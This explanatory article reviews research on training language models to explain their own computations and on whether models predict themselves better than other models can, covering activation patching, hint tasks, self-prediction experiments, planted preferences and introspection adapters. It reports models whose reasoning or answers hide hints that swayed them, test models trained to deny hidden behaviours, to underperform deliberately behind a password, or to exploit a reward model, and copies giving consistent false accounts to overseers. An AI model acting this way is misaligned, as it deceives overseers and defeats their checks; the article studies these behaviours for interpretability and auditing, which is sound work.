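# Training language models to explain their own computations, and whether they explain themselves better than other models can

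## What does it mean for a language model to explain its own computations?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. When asked why it gave an answer, a chatbot will usually produce a fluent reason. But it generates that reason in the same way as the rest of its text, and ordinary training does little to check the reason against the computation behind the answer. Since about 2024, several research groups have tried to fix this by running experiments to find what a model's answers depend on, then training a model to give explanations that match the findings.

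In this work, an *explainer model* learns to describe a *target model*, the one being studied. The explainer may start out as a copy of the target or as a different model, and much of the argument in the field is about whether starting as a copy gives it any advantage.

### Inside the network

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

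A layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the activation after attention's output is added. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

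A single one of the activation's 4,096 numbers often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. A feature $v$ is active on a token when the activation $h$ points strongly along $v$, that is, when $h \cdot v$ is large. Researchers usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a long dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is the dictionary and almost every entry of $z$ is zero. A public collection for Llama-3.1-8B holds about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the length of the activation.

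The autoencoder finds directions, called features, but doesn't name them. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes a label. If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names". These labels are guesses, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal effect on what the model does.

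*Fine-tuning* means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an explainer, each example pairs a question about the target with a correct answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made correct explanations more probable by adjusting the explainer to minimise $-\log p(E \mid q)$, where $q$ is the question and $E$ is the correct explanation. They used tens of thousands of examples, so they needed a way to obtain that many correct answers.

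### Two experiments that supply the answers

Activation patching shows which part of a model's internal state carries a given piece of information. For example, a model given the text "Paris is the capital of" should continue with "France". Researchers save the activations from a separate run on "Rome is the capital of", then rerun the Paris text, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Rome run. If the model now answers "Italy", the Rome activation was enough, in that context, to carry the change of city. If it still answers "France", the information that mattered was somewhere else. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, interprets the two outcomes this way. An explainer's task is to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

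Patching results depend on how the contrasting run is built. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods: adding random noise to the subject of a sentence, and swapping in a related subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the apparent importance of certain layers peaked two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps, because noise can push a model into states it would never normally enter. Li and colleagues use swaps, as in the Paris and Rome pair. But an explainer trained on patching results still learns the outcome of one particular intervention, and a different intervention might have given a different "true" answer.

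A simpler method, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to delete part of the prompt and compare the model's outputs with and without it. The usual form is the *hint task*. For example, a model might answer A to a multiple-choice question about the first US president, then answer B when the line "Hint: B" is added. Only the hint differs between the two runs, so the hint caused the switch. An explanation that gives only historical reasons for B might sound plausible, but it omits this cause. A *faithful explanation* mentions the hint or states the *counterfactual*, that the model would have answered A without the hint. If the model instead picks B both with and without the hint, an explanation that credits the hint is wrong, even though the answer matches the hint.

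Li and colleagues built their hint task from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, and chose the hinted letter at random. The explainer sees the question with its hint and predicts whether the target's answer would change if the hint were removed and, if so, to which letter. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, since otherwise an explainer could score well by always giving the same reply. To get this balance, they adjusted the hint for each target model. If the letter is B, the hint for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, is "The answer is B", while the hint for Llama-3.1-8B gives B only as the answer to a previous, unrelated question.

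Models often answer with some randomness, so a single rerun can mislead. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) rerun each question four times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion. If it did, they count the suggestion as influential when at most one rerun gives the same answer, and as non-influential when at least three do. They leave cases with two unscored. This rule measures whether the answer depends on the suggestion, so it misses suggestions that only made the model surer of an answer it would have given anyway.

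### What models report without training

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and one might hope that this reasoning would mention a hint that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the two findings that made people doubt this. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and other biasing features of a prompt shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models built for long reasoning, counting only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

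Young's own results are more encouraging. He ran 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong option, and checked the reasoning wherever a model had switched to that option. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and he suggests this may have raised the rates. Acknowledgement fell to 35.5% when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, and rose to 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. Reasoning traces can therefore mention hints often, but the rate depends on the model, the hint and the scoring method. A second scoring method put the overall rate at 82.6%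 instead of 69.7%.

A model's reasoning can refer to an influence that the answer shown to the user leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained keywords referring to the hint but the final answer did not. Keywords are a loose measure, because text can refer to a hint without saying that it had any effect.

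Zhou and colleagues tested final answers more directly by instructing each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer relied on. Nine of the eleven frontier models named a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. The other two models named the suggestion more often but not much more accurately. GPT-5 mini, for example, named it in 71% of the cases where it had influenced the answer and in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a measure that counts both kinds of error, on which guessing scores 0.50.

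Asking the counterfactual question directly does not help much either. Li and colleagues built a test set roughly balanced between cases where removing the hint changes the model's answer and cases where it doesn't, but untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. Its predictions were correct in 96.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same and 10.3% of those where it changed. (They also cite Chen and colleagues as finding that no untrained model ever reports using a hint, which is a stronger claim than the 25% and 39% figures support.) *Introspective Coupling* (2026) makes it less likely that models fail like this simply because the question is unfamiliar. Its untrained model saw worked examples in its prompt and still matched the true explanation only 14% to 18% of the time on three tasks, one of them a hint task.

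For a single hint, rerunning the model without it is a better method than asking for an explanation, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as the reference standard. But the computation required grows with the number of things to remove, and patching every layer and token takes far more. Many users also can't run such tests. In her essay *Introspective Interpretability* (2024), Belinda Li, first author of the paper on training models to explain their computations, gives the example of a model that diagnoses acid reflux and a user who wants to know what drove the diagnosis. The user can type a follow-up question but is unlikely to have the tools to experiment on the network.

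### The self-versus-other test

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a trained explainer could correctly predict how the target responds to hints. The explainer may have learned from its training examples how the target tends to act, for instance that it follows hints on law questions and ignores them on arithmetic. This is a *behavioural prior*, and any capable model could learn it from the same examples. Or the explainer may also use information about its own internal state that an outsider does not have, which is *privileged access*.

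Telling these apart takes two models. Researchers can run model A many times to collect facts about it, then fine-tune both A and another model, B, on those facts and ask both new questions about A. Both models had the chance to learn whatever the examples contain, so if A still predicts itself better than B does, A has something that B lacks. The margin by which A does better is its *self-advantage*.

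Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set out this test for behaviour. They ask a model about the output it would give to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the number it gives would be odd or even. They ask for a property of the output because a model could give the output itself just by responding to the prompt. In their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. Knowing that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't count, because other models can work it out. The report "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might be introspective, unless the model's training data included many corrections of its multiplication, from which another model could draw the same conclusion.

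The *Privileged Access Hypothesis* of Li and colleagues extends the idea from a model's behaviour to its internal computations. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. Some experiments have found this advantage and others have not.

For a fair comparison, B must not lose merely because it is the weaker learner. Binder and colleagues include pairs in which B is generally more capable, and Li and colleagues also swap the roles, with Qwen explaining Llama and Llama explaining Qwen. Li's essay requires that both models get equal resources for training and answering, and access to A's inputs and outputs. Otherwise A could win just by running itself and describing the output, which B could do equally well if it could run A.

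Fine-tuning changes a model, so it is also not obvious which version "itself" refers to. Binder and colleagues fine-tune model A first, then train model B on the changed A's behaviour and score both models against that behaviour. Li and colleagues score the trained copy against the original model, so their explainer is, strictly, describing an earlier version of itself. They acknowledge this and argue that explaining the original model is more useful.

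A self-advantage does not show how A gets its answers, and some researchers want stricter conditions before they call it introspection. Finding no advantage is also ambiguous, because if the examples are enough for any model to predict A, B will match A regardless of what A can access.

How to check a model's explanation also depends on the question. If the question is about its outputs, such as whether it would answer B to a given prompt, running the model gives the correct reply. If it is about its internal states, such as what kind of input activates a certain direction at layer 12, the reply is compared with a label that may itself be mistaken. If it is about the causes of an output, checking the reply takes an intervention, such as removing a hint from the prompt. A model can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, it could predict perfectly that it will answer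 B but be unable to tell that the hint is the reason.

The hint task is closer to the first kind of question than it looks, because the answer without the hint is just the model's output on a shorter prompt. Li and colleagues note that the task resembles the work of Binder and colleagues. Activation patching is harder to treat as predicting the model's output on another prompt, because generally no ordinary prompt puts a model into the patched state.

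## Can a model be trained to predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

On short, simple questions, a model can be trained to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, then trained other models on the same facts about those answers. In most pairings, the model predicting itself was much more accurate. They used four models from 2024 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's Llama 70B. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones, but later studies such as *Would this change your answer?* use the same design.

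### From a prompt to a score

To make a training example, the researchers run the model on an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", at temperature 0, so that it gives its most probable answer. In the paper's illustration, the answer is "Togo". They then write a question about a property of that answer, here its second character: if you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second character of your response? The correct reply is "o", and fine-tuning makes it more probable. The training example contains the question and the letter, but not the word "Togo".

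A test question works the same way, but uses a kind of prompt that was not in the training data. Suppose the trained model continues "sheep, lion, cow" with "horse". In a separate conversation that does not include this answer, the researchers ask the model for the second character of the response it would give. The correct answer is "o", and "i" would be wrong even if most other models would continue the list with "pig".

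The model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Otherwise it could write "horse" and then read off the letter, which would make the task much easier.

Other questions ask for the first or third character of the answer, one of its first three words, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, or whether the choice would be one of two named options. Some are about values. For example, one prompt asks whether to charge customers for software updates, and the matching question asks whether the model would have picked the more wealth-seeking option.

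Each model was trained on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of prompt: unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, science questions, dilemmas about wealth, and dilemmas about power. It was tested on six other kinds: unfinished story sentences, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, MMLU exam questions, dilemmas about short-term rewards, and dilemmas about survival.

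Binder and colleagues compare every score with the score a model would get by always predicting the most common answer to that type of question. For example, if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" scores 80%. They count any score that doesn't beat this baseline as a failure.

### What training changed

Before training, only GPT-4o beat the baseline, and only slightly. On the held-out tasks, it predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, against 26.4% for Llama 70B and 16.3% for GPT-3.5. Training raised these figures to 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.8% when predicting the second character of its answer, but only from 7.4% to 8.8% when predicting the third word.

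Some of this improvement came from models refusing less often, which doesn't require self-knowledge. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes explaining that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and the researchers scored each refusal as a wrong prediction. Training almost eliminated refusals. In replies to readers of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, their post on the forum LessWrong about the paper, Binder and colleagues accept that getting models to follow the format at all is a big confounder. They say the gap between self-trained and cross-trained models still needs explaining.

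The untrained models had little advantage in predicting their own behaviour either. Without training, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less accurately than Llama predicted it. Newer models may differ. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without special training, though in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) an outside model given the same behavioural record predicted the models' behaviour better than they did.

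### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

A *cross-trained* model is fine-tuned on facts about another model's behaviour. The table gives the accuracy for each pairing, averaged over all tasks and properties. The figures come from the appendix of Binder and colleagues' paper, and a dash marks a pairing they did not report.

| Target model | Predicting itself | Predicted by GPT-4o | Predicted by GPT-4 | Predicted by Llama 70B | Predicted by GPT-3.5 |
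|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | – | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| Llama 70B | 49% | 32% | – | – | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 38% | – | – | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 37% | – | 34% | – |

The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 70B is the most useful because the researchers had each model predict the other. GPT-4o was generally more capable, yet it predicted Llama about 17 points less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o about 13 points less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself. If one model were simply the better learner, it should have predicted both models more accurately.

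GPT-3.5 is the exception. Its advantage over GPT-4o was 0.8 points, and it disappeared on new prompts from the six kinds used in training. Binder and colleagues wrote in replies on LessWrong that GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers fairly well when asked for them directly but struggled to extract a property from them.

### Was the other model at a disadvantage?

The self-trained and cross-trained models saw the same number and mix of examples. The cross-trained model had a small advantage because its examples came from the target after fine-tuning, and the researchers tested both models on predicting that version's behaviour. The target had learned from examples of its behaviour before fine-tuning.

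More training data did not close the gap between GPT-4o's predictions of Llama and Llama's predictions of itself. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, and was 35.1% with 30,000. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself.

A LessWrong commenter pointed out another possible handicap for cross-trained models. Binder and colleagues had asked every model about "your" response, which was misleading for a cross-trained model because the correct answer described a different model. They had not checked this at the time, but they later replaced "you" with "another model" in the prompts used to train GPT-4o to predict GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below the 48.6% GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself in that comparison.

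Training might also make a model's behaviour more uniform, and so easier to predict. To control for this, the researchers resampled the test prompts until the model's answers were as varied after training as before, and the results held.

Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection requires the second model to have all of the first model's training data. Nobody outside the developers could supply that, so this part of the definition remains untested. They assume that thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour are roughly as good.

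In the appendix, Binder and colleagues also measured how often each cross-trained model's predictions matched its own behaviour. All nine models matched their own behaviour more often than the target's. After training on Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o made predictions that matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and GPT-4o's own behaviour 42% of the time. So cross-training seems to have taught GPT-4o little about Llama in particular. It seems instead to have taught GPT-4o to work out its own answer to the embedded prompt and report the requested property, which is correct only when Llama's answer shares that property. That would also explain why extra examples stopped helping.

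### Predicting how often

The training used only each model's single most probable answer, with no information about how likely the alternatives were. Even so, the self-trained models' predictions reflected those likelihoods to some extent.

If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model, asked many times to predict that character, would therefore say "a" 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies.

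Self-training reduced Llama's calibration gap on the second character of animal names from 23.0 points to 8.7, while GPT-4o, cross-trained to predict Llama, had a gap of 21.3. With GPT-4o as the target, the self-trained model was better calibrated on all four properties tested. The results were weaker with Llama as the target. On questions about values, the self-trained model's gap was 25.3 points, compared with 19.5 for the cross-trained model.

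### Changing the model and asking again

A model trained to predict its own behaviour might have stored a description of that behaviour during training. If so, its predictions should become outdated when its behaviour later changes.

To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o again, on 1,000 answers that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. The examples contained no hypothetical questions or predictions. This training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, including on prompts outside the new training set. The researchers then chose held-out prompts on which the old and new versions gave different results, and asked the new version to predict its own behaviour on them.

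GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 showed a larger difference, 33.6% against 12.2%. Yes-or-no properties are the easiest to interpret because, on prompts where the behaviour changed, a prediction must match either the old behaviour or the new, and a model with no leaning would match each half the time. On the questions about values, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 76.0% of the time.

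The result was less clear for other models. On average, Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (30.4% against 19.5%), but when it predicted whether its choice would be one of two named options, its predictions matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues also describe the results for GPT-3.5 as weaker.

The effect was also fragile, as models trained on more than 1,000 of the new examples began to lose the ability to predict themselves at all. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples reduced this decline, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple. Later work on introspective coupling examines how a model's explanations track changes in the model.

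### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model predicts itself by running part of its normal computation, which they call *self-simulation*. For example, if asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first work out internally that it would continue with "Fuji", then take the second character, "u". Both steps would happen in one pass through the network, before the model writes anything. They did not examine the network's activations to test this.

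If a model bases each prediction about itself on the answer it would currently give, that would explain much of these findings. Changing its answers would automatically change its predictions, with no stored self-description to update. If the model has several candidate answers, its predictions could also reflect their relative odds, which would explain the calibration.

Critics on LessWrong thought this made the finding less interesting. One, addressed as Thane, argued that fine-tuning may teach a model to ignore the hypothetical wording, so that it treats "If you were asked for the next country, what would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the next country?" The model would then be answering an ordinary two-step question, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, it predicts itself better than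 other models do because it tends to give the same answer twice. Another commenter compared this to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models would probably agree with each other most, but that would not make linear regression introspective.

Binder and colleagues conceded that the words "if you were asked" may not matter. But they replied that any well-informed model can answer the two-step question about the president, whereas here the intermediate answer varies from model to model and the second model could not learn it even from thousands of examples. They also argued that simulation can teach a model something about itself. A person might discover a moral commitment by imagining what they would do in the trolley problem, and a model can learn something similar by working out which option it would choose and identifying that option as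 the wealth-seeking one.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "introspection". The finding that cross-trained models keep predicting themselves fits Thane's account of what the training teaches. The advantage remains, since a model's own answer is information that an outsider lacks, but this gives no reason to think that the model knows *why* it would give that answer. Lindsey reaches a similar view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), arguing that the advantage comes from access to the model's own learned abstractions and that the experiments do not show that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

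Thane proposed a harder test, arguing that a model with a real picture of its own dispositions should be able to predict, without simulating the review, that it would review a violent film negatively. Binder and colleagues agreed that longer responses would be a better challenge, and they had already tried some.

### Where self-prediction failed

Accuracy fell quickly for later words in the response. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Llama's figures were 67.3%, 12.2% and 6.1%. A drop like this would be expected if the models were simulating themselves, because a model normally produces text one token at a time and would have to simulate several steps in a single pass to predict the third word.

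Most models also failed to beat the baseline on questions about a whole response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an explanation, or whether a film review would be positive. Binder and colleagues tried these questions in earlier experiments but left them out of the main evaluation, reasoning that they could not test for a self-advantage on something no model can predict. That is reasonable, but it means the headline accuracies are averages over only the kinds of question that models had some chance of answering.

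The training barely improved scores on other tests of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether a model understands what it is and what situation it is in, self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48 and the untrained model scored 0.47. A control version, trained on similar tasks that it could solve from examples in the prompt, scored 0.49. The only clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on a task about predicting the model's own next tokens, which closely resembles the training. Self-trained GPT-4o also got no better at coordinating with copies of itself. That ability would be a safety concern because copies that can anticipate one another could give consistent false accounts to the people overseeing them.

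Self-training also did little to help GPT-4o answer questions about what influences its answers. In one task, a user says that a Stanford professor favours option B, the model answers B, and the user asks whether it would have answered differently without that remark. In another, the model must predict whether it would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Self-trained GPT-4o scored between 50% and 55% on these tasks and on predicting whether its answers were correct, about the same as the untrained and control versions.

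*Would this change your answer?* reports that Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway an answer, meaning that models did not predict this about themselves better than other models could. It also found no self-advantage on its own counterfactual questions. Li and colleagues did find one on their hint task, while *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage.

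## Can a model report preferences, habits or signals that were planted in it?

When a model reports that it chose a flat mainly for the natural light, researchers usually can't check the report because they don't know the true cause. Several research groups get round this by planting the cause themselves. They train a preference or habit into a model, or add a signal to its activations, and then ask the model about it. Because they chose the correct answer, they can check the model's report against it and also use it for training. If they choose it at random, the model can't get it right by guessing what most people would prefer.

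### Preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 kinds of choice, each on behalf of a different character, so that Macbeth always chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ on the same five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, one per attribute, and the character prefers the option with the higher score:

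$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i \, o_i$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for floor area and −50 for ceiling height, and the condos match on everything else. Condo A has rescaled values of 0.9 for area and 0.8 for ceiling height, and condo B has 0.5 and 0.2. A scores 72 − 40 = 32 and B scores 40 − 10 = 30, so Macbeth picks A. Each model learned from 50 choices per character, 5,000 in total, and the examples did not include the weights.

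A model may not learn exactly the weights that the researchers drew, so they measured what it had learned. Each model made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the five weights that best accounted for those choices. The estimated weights correlated closely with the drawn ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini).

They then asked each model to state its weights instead of choosing, and averaged ten replies per character. Each request started a new conversation, so the model could not look back at its choices. In the condo example, the measured weights might be +75 for area and −40 for ceiling height, while the model states +60 and +10, which is roughly right about area and wrong about ceiling height. The researchers computed a single correlation across all 500 pairs of measured and stated weights, five per character. A model scores well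 if it gets the direction and relative size of its weights right. The overall scale doesn't matter, so a model that stated every weight at half its measured size would still score 1.

The correlation between stated and measured weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the stated weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured ones. The original models, without the planted preferences, gave weights for the same choices that had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' measured weights, so general knowledge about condos cannot explain the result.

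Next, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct statements of the weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest published correlation for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had planted. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and measured the weights each model used without any relevant fine-tuning. After training on statements about the original characters, the correlation between stated and measured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

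This last result is hard to interpret because the weights were not random. A model's choices for Valjean and its account of those choices could both come from text about Valjean in its training data, and another model trained on similar text might give the same account. Training the models to report weights may also have taught them how to use the scale. Without that training, a model might give price a weight of +80 because price matters a lot, when a preference for cheap cereal should have a negative weight. Training examples with many negative weights could correct that mistake without improving the model's knowledge of itself.

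Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning that planted the preference weights may also have trained the model to state them. The model's choices and statements would then share a cause, but the model would not be inspecting how it chooses. Lindsey draws a similar distinction between self-modelling and introspection.

The study does not test for privileged access because it has no outside explainer. The original models could not serve as one, since they had never seen the characters' choices. Planting also makes a fair outsider hard to find, because a second model fine-tuned on the same 5,000 choices would acquire the same preferences and would then be describing itself. Researchers could instead use the small differences between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which learned imperfectly from the same examples, and check whether each model's statements match its own measured weights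 better than they match the other model's.

### Habits

Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of planting something in a model and then asking the model about it. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking or avoiding risks, and found that the models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy. The examples showed only behaviour, with no statements such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking". Plunkett and colleagues suggest that either the model has some access to its tendency, or learning to take risks also makes it more likely to describe itself as a risk-taker.

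These descriptions are unreliable without further training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to improve them with a single add-on that works across many altered models. They made hundreds of variants of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit. One mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, one adds errors only when asked to fix spelling, and another answers maths questions correctly only when given a password. The habits fall into eight categories, some harmful and some harmless.

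Each habit is stored in a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model or remove. The researchers then trained one more adapter, $A$, to work with all the variants. At each step they attached a variant's habit adapter $\Delta_i$ to the base model $M$, added $A$, asked a general question such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted $A$ to minimise

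$$-\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is a first-person description of the habit, and $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. Only $A$ changes during this training. Since every variant shares $A$ and gets similar questions, memorising the descriptions is not enough. To give the right description, $A$ has to respond to something that $\Delta_i$ changed in the model. The researchers also removed explicit mentions of the habits from much of the data used to train the variants, so that the variants would not simply learn the descriptions along with the behaviour.

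A second stage was meant to reduce false reports. The researchers set aside a tenth of the habits and had the adapter describe them, and another language model graded each description from 1 to 10. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. In each pair, the better answer had a grade of at least 7 and scored at least two points higher than the other.

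The method worked better in larger models when tested on new habits from the training categories. In the Qwen3 family, with only the first stage of training, accuracy rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy was under 10% at every size. Training on more categories also helped. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on new habits from the training categories was 20.5% after training on one category and 64.4% after training on seven.

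Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on models very different from those used in training. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each given one of 14 worrying behaviours and then trained to deny it. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another test used nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. The adapter's reports, condensed to five guesses, included this compliance 57.8% of the time but never mentioned the cipher.

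A model built to exploit the flaws of a *reward model*, which scores answers during training, had 52 known habits. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it. It never reported the goal behind all 52, which was to score well with the reward model.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the habits it had trained on, it tended to report those habits anyway, especially on the unaltered base model. They also tested it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately. It reported deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time on these models, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models with other problems. Most of these reports gave wrong details taken from the adapter's training examples, such as that the model answers current-affairs questions incorrectly unless given a password.

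The reports also depend on the mix of habits used in training. Adding the harmless role-play category cut the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on so many harmless habits made the adapter less likely to predict harmful ones. If so, each report is partly a guess based on which habits were common in training. The adapter's tendency to invent familiar habits for unaltered models also suggests this.

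A developer may also want to know about habits a model had before the adapter was trained. To test whether the adapter can report these, the researchers started the whole procedure from two AuditBench models and never trained the adapter to report their hidden behaviours. It reported them 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added to the model after the adapter's training. The adapter therefore seems better at reporting what has changed since its training than what was already there, but even 8% is notable because those models had never revealed the behaviours when asked directly.

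In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a single fixed vector at one layer multiplied the reporting rate by 2.38, and a minimal adapter at one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. In one variant that the researchers examined closely, words related to the habit could be recovered from the middle layers without any adapter, but they faded before the final layers. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out information the model already has. That fits a finding cited in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) that a vector specific to the tendency can reproduce the self-description in Betley's original effect.

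Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which requires an advantage over an outside model. The other AuditBench tools don't provide that comparison, because none of them had learned from the same variants and descriptions. A fair test would train an outside model on samples of each variant's behaviour, paired with the same descriptions. That model would probably recognise a habit like mentioning tidal pools from a few samples. Habits that appear rarely, or only after a trigger, would better test whether a variant can report more about itself than an outside model can infer from its behaviour.

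### Signals added to the activations

Researchers can also plant something in a model without training it. They record its activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activations on prompts about unrelated words. This leaves a vector $v$ that roughly represents bread, and they add it to the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. Adding a vector like this is called *steering*, or *concept injection* when the aim is to see whether the model can report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey injected concepts into Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected "thought" and what it was about. The best model succeeded about 20% of the time.

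Ordinary post-training affects a model's ability to detect injected signals, even when the training has nothing to do with injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. The version trained to imitate good answers scored −11.5 points, meaning it reported injections more often when there were none than when there were. The version with further DPO training scored +9.8.

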